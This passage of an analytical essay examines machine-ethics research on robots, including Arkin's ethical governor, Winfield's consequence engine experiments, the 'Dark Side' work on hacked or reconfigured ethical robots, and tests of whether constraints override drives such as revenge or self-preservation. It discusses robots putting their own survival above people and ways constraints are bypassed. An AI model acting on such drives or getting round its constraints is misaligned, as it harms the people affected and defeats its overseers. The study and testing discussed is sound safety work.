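Each class of weapon has its own guilt limit, and the most destructive weapons have the lowest limits. When $V$ passes a limit, the adaptor disables that class. When $V$ reaches the maximum, the robot can no longer attack, though it can still do jobs such as reconnaissance. $V$ never falls during a mission unless an operator intervenes.

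In a MissionLab simulation, an unmanned helicopter carried guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun. It bombed an enemy unit after predicting no civilian harm, but the bomb killed two civilians and badly damaged a building. The mission was of medium importance, so $a$ was 0.75, and the maximum guilt was 100.

| Harm | Weight | Amount | Guilt added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | $\infty$ | 0 | 0 |
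| Civilian casualties | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Civilian casualties beyond the acceptable level | 50 | 1 | 37.5 |
| Building damage beyond the acceptable level | 25 | 1 | 18.75 |
| **Total** | | | **57.75** |

(Zero times infinity is not defined, but the published calculation treats it as zero. It also leaves out $b$ and $\theta$.)

The guilt total passed the limit for bombs, so the adaptor disabled them. The helicopter attacked its next target with missiles and again killed more civilians than predicted. The guilt total then reached its maximum, and the adaptor disabled every weapon.

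The adaptor acts only after a violation or an unexpected harm. Two people had died before it restricted anything, and it allowed another deadly attack before it disabled the rest. A similar adaptor in the guard robot might disable the arm after one blow, which would help the next detainee but not the man whose wrist was already broken.

Arkin and colleagues stress that the weights are placeholders, but the resulting number, strangely, reflects the robot's error in predicting harm more than the harm itself. Each death adds 0.75, while misjudging the number of deaths adds 37.5. An attack that killed ten civilians, exactly as predicted and within the acceptable level, would add at most 7.5. It might add nothing, because the adaptor's self-assessment starts from the gap between prediction and outcome.

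Military necessity also affects guilt. In a mission of medium importance, two attacks with the results in the table would push guilt past the maximum. In a highly important mission, $a$ is 0.5 and each attack adds 38.5, so it would take three attacks to pass the maximum.

The adaptor also doesn't work out what went wrong. Briggs suggests that guilt of this kind is a simple substitute for a full diagnosis, or a measure of how far the robot should rely on its own ethical competence. That defence seems fair, since a robot that has twice misjudged a bomb's effects probably should stop dropping bombs, even if nobody yet knows why. Arkin's group planned a review after each mission that could turn such errors into new prohibitions, but had not implemented it.

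### Leaving out anger and self-preservation

Robert the robot needed an ethical check partly because his designers had given him a desire for revenge, which Arkin would leave out. Human soldiers sometimes kill civilians out of anger or fear for their own lives, but an engineer can build a military robot with no anger and little or no drive to preserve itself. Arkin and colleagues argue that such a robot can and should value civilian lives above its own survival, so it could never use self-defence as an excuse for killing them.

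This is a good argument, though a limited one. A desire that the robot lacks cannot override a constraint. Such a robot could also wait longer before firing at someone who might be a civilian, since waiting risks, at worst, the loss of a machine.

Arkin's survey of roboticists, policymakers, soldiers and the public found some support for being selective about which emotions a military robot has. Of the respondents, 75% were against anger, while 59% thought sympathy would be beneficial and 49% thought guilt would be.

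But leaving out anger doesn't leave the robot without motivations. The simulated drone had none, and it still tried to bomb a funeral, because its controller had a mission to attack enemies. Arkin and colleagues also allow a robot to defend human soldiers who are under attack, and a strong drive to protect them could favour firing into a crowd as much as a drive for self-preservation would. Owners of expensive robots will probably want them to avoid damage too, as the designers of Alfred, the contest robot that backed away from collisions, did. Arkin and colleagues themselves concede that there is no guarantee that anyone will build military robots to put civilians first. (Whether self-preservation can arise in a robot without anyone programming it is a separate problem.)

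### A perfect reasoner with the wrong facts

A governor can apply every rule correctly and still permit an atrocity if its inputs are wrong, which is the same objection Briggs raised earlier. His soda-can robot needed to know only who owned a tower, but a military robot has to recognise whether a soldier is surrendering. It may also need to work out what people intend, especially in a counter-insurgency, where combatants and civilians can look alike.

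Arkin's certainty threshold guards against mistakes only when the software reports low certainty. If the software classifies a man with a shovel as a combatant with certainty 0.97, the threshold doesn't help.

Missing information about a prohibition may be worse than missing information about a target. If the drone cannot identify a target, it holds its fire, but a prohibition blocks an attack only if the evidence shows that it applies. If nobody has marked the cemetery on the map, the software may never register that the target is near a landmark, and it then presumably treats the prohibition as not applying.

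A governor with flawless logic can still let forbidden attacks through if its perception is imperfect. Suppose it faces 1,000 proposed attacks that the laws of war forbid and recognises 98% of them as forbidden. It blocks those 980, but the other 20 pass the prohibition test.

Some of the 20 might not end in a shot, because the governor also requires an obligation to fire before it lets the robot shoot. If an obligation appears to apply in half of them, the robot makes ten forbidden attacks. A better theorem prover would not prevent any of these attacks, because the reasoning was already perfect.

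Better perception would help, but the improvement would have to be large. If the errors are independent, the chance of recognising all 1,000 cases at 98% accuracy is about one in 600 million. At 99.9%, there is still a 63% chance of missing at least one. In practice the errors would probably cluster. The software might average 98% because it recognises nearly every surrendering soldier with raised hands, yet still miss nearly every wounded one under a blanket.

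Briggs's slides quote Arkin as saying that he doesn't expect a robot to be perfectly ethical in battle, but is convinced that robots "can perform more ethically than human soldiers are capable of". On this view, a robot's mistakes should be compared with those of human soldiers. If soldiers recognised only 95% of the same 1,000 cases, they would miss 50, and the robot's 20 misses would be an improvement.

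Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that, in most situations, the technology of the time could not distinguish legitimate targets accurately enough. They expect robots to surpass humans eventually, because robots can process data faster, carry more kinds of sensors and combine information from many viewpoints. Arkin told Weng that he would use these robots only in narrow situations, such as clearing a building or countering a sniper, and only in high-intensity wars between states. He would keep them out of counter-insurgency, where Briggs expects the most trouble.

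This answers the demand for perfection, but it depends on a factual claim that the MissionLab scenarios did not test. None of them compared the governor with human soldiers or used real sensors. The comparison also depends on how often robots and soldiers face such decisions. In Arkin's survey, 69% of participants thought that robots would make it easier to start wars. If the robots in the example faced 3,000 forbidden cases because commanders used them more freely, they would miss 60, which is more than the soldiers missed in 1,000.

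Even without an override that permits forbidden attacks, the system can fire wrongly if an error in perception makes a forbidden attack look obligatory. Arkin and colleagues' claim that such a system "can only err on the side of not firing" is therefore too broad, though it is true of errors by operators who want to break the rules.

### From the battlefield to the pill box

The army project ended around 2010. Arkin said he had received little or no feedback from the Defense Department, and told Weng that the prototype was never intended for field use. His group has since applied the ideas to healthcare and other everyday settings.

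The group and colleagues at Tufts University built an *intervening ethical governor* for people with early Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. The disease can stiffen a patient's face, which the caregiver may misread as coldness, damaging their relationship. The governor's rules come from occupational therapy guides instead of the laws of war. If one person starts shouting or walks out of the room, the robot intervenes. A version of the adaptor now models shame, embarrassment and empathy as well as guilt, to choose gentler, nonverbal cues before a quarrel escalates. In 2017 the group was testing the robot with people aged 50 or over, but had not yet tried it with Parkinson's patients.

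This governor makes the robot act when people go outside acceptable limits, which is almost the opposite of the original military governor's job of suppressing the robot's own actions. Success with patients would be valuable, but it would provide little evidence about whether the governor can restrain a robot motivated to do harm.

The group then turned to cases in which ethical theories disagree. *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner, 2019) describes a three-year project on how a robot could reconcile the theories' different answers.

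In *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022) surveyed 100 members of the public and 22 ethics experts to collect human judgments for this architecture. They asked about deceiving two people for their own good, an older adult who was struggling to sort pills and a child who kept losing at Connect Four. The public gave their own opinions, while the experts answered according to established theories such as utilitarianism and Kantian ethics.

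When the adult had sorted half the pills wrongly and the child had lost five games in a row, respondents were less willing to accept deception in the pill task than in the game. The difference was statistically significant for the public's opinions and for four of the five theories. When each person had made only one mistake, the difference was significant for just one theory, the ethics of care. The survey had so few experts, some of whom answered "uncertain", that it could easily have missed differences for the other theories.

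The survey shows designers what people consider acceptable, but it did not test whether a robot that wanted to deceive someone could be stopped. The planned architecture would be able to switch between ethical frameworks, which could create a new way around a constraint. If one framework forbids lying to the patient and another permits it, a robot that wants to finish the pill-sorting quickly must not be able to influence which framework applies.

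## Will a robot that predicts consequences put its own safety last?

Arkin would largely leave self-preservation out of military robots. Researchers at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built small robots that protect themselves but whose rules put human safety first. Arkin's governor checks a proposed attack against stored prohibitions, while the Bristol robots simulate the consequences of each action they could take and compare them.

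### A simulator inside the robot

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, call this mechanism a *consequence engine*. Roboticists had long tested new code in a simulator before trying it on a real machine. The consequence engine runs a simulator while the robot is moving, with a model of the robot, of anyone nearby and of the surroundings. It repeats the same loop:

1. It copies everyone's current position and heading into the simulator.
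2. It takes one of the robot's possible next actions and simulates the following seconds, including what the others would do in that time.
3. It scores the predicted danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), separately for the robot and for each person.
4. It goes back to the starting positions and does the same for every other possible action.
5. It applies a rule to the full set of scores and passes the weighted actions to the robot's ordinary controller, which selects one.

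The engine runs alongside the controller, and the robot can drive without the engine, so engineers can add it to a robot that already works. But if the engine crashed, the robot could keep moving normally with no ethical rule.

### The hole in the ground

Winfield and colleagues illustrate the rule with a robot and a human who are both heading toward a hole. The robot can detect the hole, but the human isn't looking. The robot has four possible actions.

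| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, human falls in |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Low-speed collision |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, human falls in |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the rule selects an action that is safe for the robot. Otherwise it selects the action least dangerous to the human. Here the human's danger scores differ between actions, so the robot goes ahead right and bumps into her before she reaches the hole. If it had considered only itself, it would have stood still or gone left.

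When the human's scores differ, the amount of danger to the robot doesn't affect the choice. The rule would still have selected the collision if it would have destroyed the robot, a score of 10. The robot's safety has no effect even when the human would be equally safe either way. Suppose the robot could stop her equally well by bumping into her or by driving into the hole in front of her. A lexicographic priority would use the robot's own score to break that tie, but the published rule allows either action.

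*How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (Winfield, 2025), the written version of a talk, describes the chosen action as having the "lowest combined outcome values". In this example that gives the same answer, because the collision adds up to 8 and the other actions to 10, 20 and 10. But minimising the total is a different rule from the 2014 one. If the collision were worse for the robot, with a score of 7, its total would be 11. A robot that minimised the total would then stand still and let the human fall, while the 2014 rule would still save her. The published scores are consistent with both a robot that puts its own safety last and one that gives it equal weight.

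Winfield and colleagues note that their rule resembles the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which says that a robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, allow a human to come to harm. Their robot compromises the ban on injury a little, by colliding with the human, to prevent the greater harm of inaction. Winfield and colleagues do not claim that this makes the robot ethical in a sense a philosopher would accept. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* (2015), a post from the same project, answers "not very". It also quotes the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, who considered the robot ethical in a limited sense because it implements consequentialism, the view that outcomes determine whether an action is right.

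A robot that judges only by predicted outcomes will physically interfere with people when its predictions are wrong. If the human had meant to stop at the edge of the hole and look in, the robot would have run into her unnecessarily.

### One human in danger, then two

The group tested the consequence engine on e-pucks, wheeled robots small enough to hold in one hand. Robot A, named after Asimov, had the engine. Robot H stood in for a human and could only drive and avoid obstacles. The hole was a virtual square, 60 cm on each side, in an arena of 220 by 180 cm. The researchers programmed the hole's position into A's simulator, but H could not detect it.

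The simulator was too demanding for the e-puck's own computer, so it ran on a laptop connected by Wi-Fi. It ran about 600 times faster than real time, so in the half second between updates it could simulate about 300 seconds, enough to look 10 seconds ahead for each of 30 actions.

In the first trial, A drove alone to a goal on the far side of the hole and avoided the hole every time. In the second, H drove straight at the hole. A left its path and cut in front of H. H's obstacle avoidance turned H away from the hole, and A then continued to its goal. This worked in every run, although the paper does not give the number of runs.

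The group found a perfect record a little uninteresting for a paper, so it added a second stand-in, H2, which headed for the hole at the same time as H did. Winfield's blog post *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014) gives the results of 33 runs.

| Robots rescued | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 9% |
| One | 16 | 48% |
| Neither | 14 | 42% |

A rescued at least one robot in 19 of 33 runs, or about 58%. The 14 complete failures are odd, because the videos showed that A had enough time to save one robot. In one failed run, A had detected both dangers by 5.7 seconds but still hadn't settled on a target at 7.6 seconds. By 10.5 seconds it was too late to save either robot, and A then turned round and drove to its goal.

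The engine chooses again every half second, with no record of its last choice. When the two dangers are about equal, a small change in position can reverse their ranking, so A starts toward H, turns toward H2 and reaches neither. The successful runs depended on small chance differences in where and when the robots started, which sometimes let the engine detect one danger before the other and gave A a head start. In the three double rescues, A saved the first robot quickly enough to reach the second.

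Starting afresh at each update also corrects the simulator's predictions as A gets closer, since H never continues in quite the straight line that the simulator projects. This helped A when one robot was in danger, but when two were, it let A keep changing targets.

In the slides *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015) consider having the robot remember its first decision and stick to it, which they call "just as bad". That seems too harsh, because if there was time to save one human in the 14 failed runs, a robot that kept to its first choice would probably have done so in most of them. It would do badly if the human it chose stopped unaided while the other kept walking, but it could handle that case by switching only when the other rescue became clearly more urgent.

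The group deliberately added no rule for choosing between H and H2, because they thought ethicists should write it. That is sensible if the choice is between a child and an adult. But engineers could reasonably add a rule against changing targets twice a second without consulting ethicists, because it favours neither person.

These failures happened because A had two rescues to make and each interfered with the other, not because A was protecting itself. But someone who saw only the end of a failed run would see A leave two other robots to fall into a hole and drive off toward its own goal.

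### Asimov's laws on a humanoid robot

Asimov's second law requires a robot to obey humans unless that would break the first law. The third requires it to protect its own existence unless that would break either of the others. In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) programmed all three laws into an added Ethical Layer, which predicts outcomes and can block or enforce actions.

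The researchers used two Nao humanoids, each about 60 cm tall. The blue one had the Ethical Layer and the red one played the human. The arena contained two small tables, A and B, and in each experiment the researchers labelled one dangerous. The blue robot could walk at about 8 cm a second and the red one at about 3 cm, which gave the blue robot time to intervene. Both robots stopped automatically when within half a metre of each other, so the blue robot could protect the "human" by standing in the way.

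About once a second, the layer worked out which table the human was looking at and assumed the human would walk there in a straight line. It then considered sending the blue robot to either of the two tables or to one of three points on the human's path, leaving out any place the robot could not reach before the human.

Self-preservation was a number that depended on how far from the dangerous table the robot would end up. For a distance of $d$ metres, the robot's safety was

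$$I_e = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(d - 0.25)}}$$

The robot's safety score is about 0.08 at the table, 0.5 a quarter of a metre away, 0.92 at half a metre and almost 1 at a metre. The layer used the same formula for the human's safety. Obeying an order counted as 1 and ignoring it as −1.

| Experiment | Situation | Laws tested | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot's goal is the dangerous table. The human stands still and gives no order. | Third law alone | Went to the safe table |
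| 2 | The same, but the human orders the robot to the dangerous table. | Second over third | Went to the dangerous table |
| 3 | The human walks toward the dangerous table, and the robot's goal is the safe one. | First over third | Blocked the human, then went to its goal |
| 4 | The same, but the human has ordered the robot to the safe table. | First over second | Blocked the human, then followed the order |

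Vanderelst and Winfield plot five trials of each experiment and report no failures. They used the same code throughout and changed only the starting goals, the orders and the dangerous table. Five successes in five trials are encouraging, but a robot that failed 45% of the time would still succeed in all five trials about once in every twenty sets.

### A formula that does not always put the human first

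The 2017 formula doesn't fully guarantee the ranking it was meant to implement. If an action would leave the human safe, with a safety score above 0.75, its value depends on the robot's own safety and on obedience. Otherwise, its value is the human's safety score. Vanderelst and Winfield write that the robot therefore considers its own safety only if doing so neither harms the human nor leads to disobedience.

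But the layer compares the values of different actions, so the robot's safety can still outweigh the human's. For example, the robot might have no orders and be able to save the human only by standing at the dangerous table itself. She would then stop half a metre away and be safe, so the robot's own safety would determine the value of the rescue, which is at most 0.08. If the robot did nothing, she would walk to the table and the value would be her safety score, also 0.08, so the rescue is no better than doing nothing. If she would have stopped 30 cm from the danger without help, her score would be 0.62, and the robot would prefer to leave her there.

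An earlier version of the paper, *An architecture for ethical robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016), had a formula without this problem. When there is no order, an action that keeps the human safe gets the human's safety score plus the robot's. Every such action scores above 0.75, and every action that leaves the human in danger scores 0.75 or less. The rescue at the table would score about 1, and doing nothing would score 0.08. None of the four experiments would have revealed the difference between the two formulas, because the robot could block the human before either of them reached the table.

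The two versions also produce obedience differently. In the 2016 version, any order removed the robot's own safety from the calculation. In the second experiment, this gave all its options the same value, so the layer did nothing, and the robot walked to the dangerous table because the order had replaced its goal. In the 2017 version, obedience and self-preservation compete, and obedience wins because the difference between obeying and disobeying is larger than the most that the robot's safety can add. This result depends on the weights in the sum, and the robot would disobey if an engineer tripled the weight of its safety.

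Vanderelst and Winfield also ran the 2016 software with two humans walking toward two dangerous tables. The robot went to the slower human, although one would expect it to stop the faster one first and then try to reach the other. The researchers had not foreseen this. The layer added up the safety of both humans but evaluated only one action at a time, so it couldn't plan one rescue followed by another. The slower human was presumably easier to stop well away from the danger. The researchers' remedy was to verify such software formally before anyone relies on it.

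The humanoid robot dithered too. *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) reports that in three of five trials with two humans in danger, the robot started toward one and then switched to the other. Winfield calls it "pathologically indecisive". The 2016 software's threshold for intervening compared the best option with the worst, so it did not prevent switching between two rescues of almost equal value, since both could be far better than the worst option. The 2017 version compared the best option with the next best, which should help.

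Some versions of the robot could check whether a person needed help by calling out "danger!" If the human answered "ok, understood", the robot stopped treating that human as unaware and did not intervene. This would keep the robot from interfering with someone who only wanted to look into the hole, but it also means that two or three words can cancel a rescue. A robot that learned from rewards, and lost some by going near danger, might gradually start classifying any mumble as "ok, understood".

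### How much did the robot have to lose?

The e-puck rescues hardly tested self-preservation. The example gives the collision a danger of 4 for the robot, but Winfield explains that the real robots were only avoiding obstacles and never collided. The software also added no penalty for getting close to another robot. Robot A lost a few seconds on the way to its goal, and the researchers had made the pull toward a robot in danger stronger than the pull toward the goal.

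The second Nao experiment was a better test. The first experiment had shown that, without an order, the robot would avoid the dangerous table, so the order did change its behaviour. The third experiment has no such comparison for human safety. The robot had to approach the danger to block the human, and it got closer than the human did. But if it stayed half a metre away, its safety score was still 0.92, so the rescue lowered that score by less than a tenth of the maximum.

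Nobody tried strengthening the robot's motive to protect itself. Vanderelst and Winfield report that other settings for the safety curve gave similar results, but those settings change only where and how steeply the safety score falls with distance, and the score can never exceed 1. A test of the override would multiply the robot's safety score by 2, then 5, then 10, and put the human in danger each time.

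The self-protective motive was also unusually easy for the Ethical Layer to set aside when the human was in danger, because it was one term in the layer's own formula. Robert's grudge, in contrast, was in a separate module. In these robots, the only self-protective routine outside the layer was collision avoidance, and the layer never had to override it. Every rescue relied on collision avoidance to make the "human" stop or turn.

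If someone needed to be pushed or pulled to safety, a robot like Alfred, which backed away after a collision, could rank the person's life far above its own safety and still retreat on contact. The ethical layer is too slow to stop a reflex.

### The same predictions, used against the human

The "Dark Side" experiments also used the Ethical Layer. In their guessing game, a one-line change made a helpful assistant competitive or aggressive. Vanderelst and Winfield plot three runs for each combination of assistant version and first choice by the human.

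The assistant could do nothing, walk to either button, or point to either button, and it predicted that the human would go wherever it pointed. The competitive version, earlier called egoistic, blocked the human's way if the human was also heading for the correct button, and gave no warning if the human was heading for the wrong one. The aggressive version never went to the correct button itself, and it stayed where it was if the human was already making a mistake.

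These experiments show that the assistant's self-interest could produce harmful behaviour when nothing restrained it, but not that an ethical constraint can override that self-interest. The assistant in the ethical version helped the human, but its own reward was left out of the total, so it had no reason to do anything else. A test of the constraint would count both rewards, rank the human's first, and then increase the assistant's.

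The consequence engine, the robot's prediction software, works the same way regardless of whose interests it serves. Winfield describes an experiment in which a robot used it only to protect itself while driving down a corridor among five others that moved at random. The robot drove slightly farther as a result, and the chance that another robot would come too close fell to zero.

### Can engineering prevent misuse?

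The 2018 version of the "Dark Side" paper describes three ways a robot's ethics could go wrong after the design stage. A manufacturer might secretly program the robot to exploit its users. A user or support engineer might choose bad settings, by mistake or on purpose. Or a hacker might change the rules of a whole fleet of driverless cars and turn them into weapons. The paper suggests removing adjustable settings, encrypting the rules, and having each robot check its rules with a secure server. It adds that these measures probably wouldn't stop a determined hacker, who could steal the keys, and concludes that guaranteeing the security of ethical robots is beyond engineering.

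This is right as a claim about guarantees, but it is also true of laws and almost any security measure. A law can punish a dishonest manufacturer, but it won't necessarily stop a hacker in another country. The experiments support the argument less than they might seem to, because the one-line change was easy for people who had written the program and had full access to it. The experiments did not test how hard it would be for an outsider to reach that line.

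Vanderelst and Winfield also argue that explicitly ethical robots are "uniquely vulnerable", because a few rules control what they do. But a driverless car with no ethical rules must still predict where pedestrians will walk and avoid hitting them. Someone who could reverse an ethical robot's ethical score could perhaps also reverse the car's preference for avoiding pedestrians. Much of the danger comes from the ability to predict people accurately, which any robot needs to some degree to move safely among them.

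A small set of rules is also easier to protect. Before each shift, for example, the assistant could simulate the guessing game with a human heading for the wrong button. The ethical version would point to the right button, the competitive version would walk to it, and the aggressive version would do nothing, so the check would catch a change to either of the last two. A hacker with full access could remove the check, but it would stop a typing error or a careless setting from affecting a patient. Engineers could also limit the robot's speed and force in hardware, which would reduce the harm it could do under any rules.

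In the 2016 version of the paper, Vanderelst and Winfield imagined that a robot whose rules failed the proposed server check would shut down. In the 2018 version, it would keep running without its explicit ethics. That makes sense for a car that is reasonably safe without them, but it would be a bad choice for a robot whose ordinary controller has a strong drive for self-protection, because anyone who blocked the connection to the server could remove the ethical constraint and leave that drive in place.

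The paper's conclusion changed as well. The 2016 version still advocated ethical robots, as long as governments regulated them. The 2018 version expresses "serious doubts" about building ethical decisions into real robots whose failures could kill people. In *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, Winfield says that two years earlier he had thought the benefits outweighed the risks, but was no longer sure. Both versions report the same three experiments, so the new conclusion came from weighing the risks differently. Fully justifying it would require comparing the harm from hacked robots with the harm that working ones would prevent, and the paper estimates neither.

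The title of Winfield's 2025 talk suggests that he has not returned to his earlier view. He said that machine ethics was still basic research by a very small community, that no ethical robots were in real-world use, and that there probably wouldn't be any for some years. If so, neither side can yet check its estimate of the risks against real cases of rescue or misuse.

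## How are overrides tested, and what did the simulated robots do?

Until ethical robots are in everyday use, evidence about overrides has to come from researchers' tests, many of them in simulation. For a 2015 paper at RO-MAN, a robotics conference, Bello and colleagues simulated a robot with a simple form of self-control.

### A robot that switches itself off

The robot, R, finds a wounded human on a ledge above a lava pit. R can give him a medical kit or push him over the edge. It has a duty to help injured comrades, and it knows that helping heals an injury and that assault causes one. R also carries the virus mentioned earlier. Once R has formed the intention to help, the virus takes control and makes it attack the man.

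The pressure toward harm comes entirely from the virus, since R has no desire for revenge or drive to protect itself. The simulation therefore tests whether R can stop an action it never chose.

The constraint comes from a theory of moral responsibility. The paper retells the case of a Canadian man who drove across town and attacked his in-laws, apparently while asleep, and was acquitted of murder. The philosopher Neil Levy argues that people cannot veto an action they are not conscious of, because they cannot compare it with their beliefs and values. Bello and colleagues gave R a mechanical version of that comparison, written in DCEC*, the logic used in Robert's demonstration. When R has formed an intention and perceives itself acting, it checks whether the action came from an intention of its own. If it finds no matching intention, it switches itself off.

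| Virus | Self-control rule | What R did |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Absent | Attacked the wounded man |
| Active | Present | Switched itself off |
| Inactive | Present | Helped the man, who recovered |

These runs are a sensible set because the first shows that R does harm without the rule, and the third shows that the rule doesn't stop R from helping. The authors claim that such a robot can detect that someone has hijacked it and veto the action. They call this a relatively minor step toward a full account of free choice, and they still had to check their proofs by machine.

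The rule checks only whose action it is, so it can allow a wrong action. If R had a grudge like Robert's, the desire would lead R to form its own intention to attack, and the rule would allow the attack because it matched that intention. A strict version of the rule could also stop harmless reflexes. Alfred, the contest robot, backed away after a collision while its plan was still to go forward, so under such a rule it might have switched itself off every time it touched a wall.

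The simulation also made detection easy, because every agent perceived everything that happened. A physical robot would have to notice its own arm moving, and by then the blow might have landed. It would also need a power switch that the virus could not reach. The paper adds a "failsafe" power-off action but does not test a virus that attacks it. The wounded man still gets no help in the second run, so an enemy who only wanted to stop the robot from treating casualties would have succeeded.

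### Two soldiers and one medical kit

The 2015 paper does not name its simulated world, but it was probably PAGI World, a two-dimensional environment that the RAIR Lab at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute had built for demonstrations of this kind. The program that controls the robot runs outside PAGI World and exchanges messages with it, so other researchers can write their own control programs in almost any programming language and test them on the same tasks.

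In one task, the robot has a duty to give health packs to injured soldiers, but there are two injured soldiers and only one pack. The robot recognises the dilemma and first looks for a creative solution, such as dividing the pack in half. If that solution satisfies its obligations well enough, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it forces itself to choose one of the soldiers.

The laboratory presented this as an answer to Winfield's e-puck, which sometimes dithered between two rescues and completed neither. It is only a partial answer, because the e-puck chose again every half second while both dangers were changing, whereas the health-pack task, as the laboratory describes it, requires a single choice. In a harder version, one soldier would get worse while the robot was on its way to the other. Deciding what counts as "well enough" is also a difficult medical question, because half a pack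 might save neither man.

The robot faces two duties here and has no motivation against either, so the task does not test an override. A tester could easily add such a motivation. Suppose one of the soldiers had kicked the robot that morning. Giving the pack to either man fulfils the duty equally well, so a grudge could decide which of them goes without, and the robot would break no rule. A single video of the robot helping the other soldier would not reveal the grudge. To detect it, the tester would have to run the task many times, swap the soldiers' positions, and count how often the one who kicked the robot got the pack. The laboratory's account includes a video but does not give the number of runs.

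### Creatures that feed on light

The largest set of simulated runs comes from a Bangor University thesis, *Simulating Ethical Behaviour in Virtual Characters* (Headleand, 2016). It builds on thought experiments by the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg, who imagined small vehicles with sensors wired directly to their motors. Even very simple wiring can make such a vehicle look frightened or aggressive.

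Headleand's versions, called Vessels, run on solar power and die if their batteries run out. They charge only near a lamp, and there may not be room for all of them. Each Vessel has a welfare score $V$ between −1 and 1, which it displays as a coloured light, from red for pain to blue for pleasure:

$$V = 0.5\,\frac{R-d}{R-r} + (p - 0.5) - b$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the lamp, $R$ is the greatest distance at which a Vessel can charge, and $r$ is the distance within which getting closer brings no further benefit. The battery level $p$ runs from 0 to 1, and $b$ is 0.5 if another Vessel has just bumped into this one. (The thesis prints $d-r$ in place of $R-d$, which would make Vessels happier farther from the lamp, contrary to its own description.)

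The egoist Vessel drives to the nearest lamp and stays there, even if this blocks a dying neighbour. The hedonist also moves away when something bumps into it. The utilitarian reacts to the average welfare of nearby Vessels, including its own, so well-charged Vessels move out and let others in. The thesis compares this to penguins taking turns in the middle of a huddle. The altruist ignores its own welfare and moves aside for any neighbour in pain.

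Headleand then combined two of these in a *value system*. A Vessel must first preserve its own existence and, second, not prevent others from preserving theirs. It acts as an altruist when its welfare is above a threshold and as an egoist when it is below. Each design ran 200 times with one, two and three lamps, always with 15 Vessels.

| Design | Average survivors, one lamp | Two lamps | Three lamps |
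|---|---|---|---|
| Egoist | 7.2 | 8.8 | 9.0 |
| Hedonist | 10.0 | 10.7 | 11.4 |
| Utilitarian | 11.5 | 12.2 | 13.8 |
| Altruist | 4.9 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| Value system, threshold −0.3 | 13.2 | 13.6 | 14.1 |
| Value system, threshold 0 | 14.1 | 14.2 | 14.8 |
| Value system, threshold 0.3 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 13.4 |

The altruists did worst because they kept leaving the lamp for others and ran out of power on the way back. When there was one lamp, letting them look after themselves when their welfare was low nearly tripled the number of survivors.

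This ranking puts self-preservation first, the reverse of what Asimov's laws require. It works well for the Vessels partly because all their lives count equally, so a Vessel saving itself counts as much as saving another. The same ranking would be much harder to defend for a robot guarding a prisoner. The result is still a practical warning for designers of self-sacrificing robots, because a robot that never stops to recharge will soon be unable to help anyone.

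Headleand considered the effect of the threshold relatively minor. That is fair if we count survivors, but with one lamp the average number of deaths per run was 0.9 at a threshold of 0 and 2.4 at a threshold of 0.3, more than two and a half times as many. A safety test should generally report failures, because a large change in a small number of failures can disappear in a high rate of success. (The thesis calls the −0.3 setting "Egoist Bias" and the 0.3 setting "Altruistic Bias". These names look reversed, since a Vessel with the lower threshold keeps giving way for longer.)

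The thesis later models emotions, but it does not test whether a norm can override one. People who watched videos of simulated characters found their ethical behaviour more believable when the characters had emotions. Viewers could also tell ethically motivated characters from others more often than chance. A designer of believable characters may well want anger to override a moral rule sometimes, but the designer of a guard robot would not.

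Headleand mentions a possible revenge experiment. If designers rewired Vessels at random, some might turn aggressively toward any Vessel that had bumped into them. Nobody built such a Vessel for the thesis, but it would be an easy way to test an override. A researcher could wire the bump sensors for revenge, add a rule against ramming, and see which controlled the motors.

### What a test of an override needs

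A laboratory testing the guard robot's rule against striking prisoners should first switch the rule off, to confirm that the robot's motivation is strong enough to make it strike.

The laboratory should then increase the desire for revenge from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 500, with the rule switched on throughout. We would expect a robot with a filter or a strict priority never to strike, whatever the value. If the robot suddenly starts to strike once the value passes 11, the rule is probably a penalty. If the designers say they installed a filter but injuries gradually become more common as the desire grows, the robot may have found a way around it, such as gripping too hard or putting the man in a cell with someone who will hurt him, so the laboratory should count injuries as well as forbidden actions.

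A test should also measure near misses. A robot whose fist stops two centimetres from a man's face has avoided hitting him, but it came closer to doing so than a robot whose arm never moved. Useful measurements include how close the robot came, how many forbidden proposals reached the last check before the motors, and how much time was left when the check blocked them.

Some of the situations should come from people who did not design the robot, or from a program that generates them at random, because designers tend to test the cases they thought of when they wrote the rules. In the hijacking simulation, for example, R concludes that it caused a result only if it knows of no other event that would have produced the same one. R might therefore be unable to tell that it had helped the wounded man if a human medic were treating him at the same time, but none of the three runs included a medic.

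| | Hijacked robot | One health pack | Vessels with a value system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the robot do harm without the constraint? | Yes, in one run | Not tested, since no motivation opposes the duty | Yes, pure egoists block dying neighbours |
| Did the researchers vary the motivation's strength? | No | No | No, but they tried three switching points |
| Did they measure near misses? | No | No | No, only survivors |
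| Were there situations they did not choose? | No | None reported | A few, since runs differed slightly |

The hijacking simulation does best on the first and most important question, but it overrides a virus. Bello and colleagues planned to add weights or strengths to their formulas later, partly to represent how strongly a reason counts for an action. Without such weights, the simulation could not have varied the strength of a motivation even if R had had one.

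MissionLab, where Arkin's governor stopped a simulated drone from bombing a funeral, would get similar marks.

### Checking every case at once

Test runs can only sample the situations a robot might face, but a model checker can examine every possible state of a reasoner if the number of states is finite. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* did this for the e-puck's consequence engine. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield first rebuilt the engine in Java, which took them less than a week.

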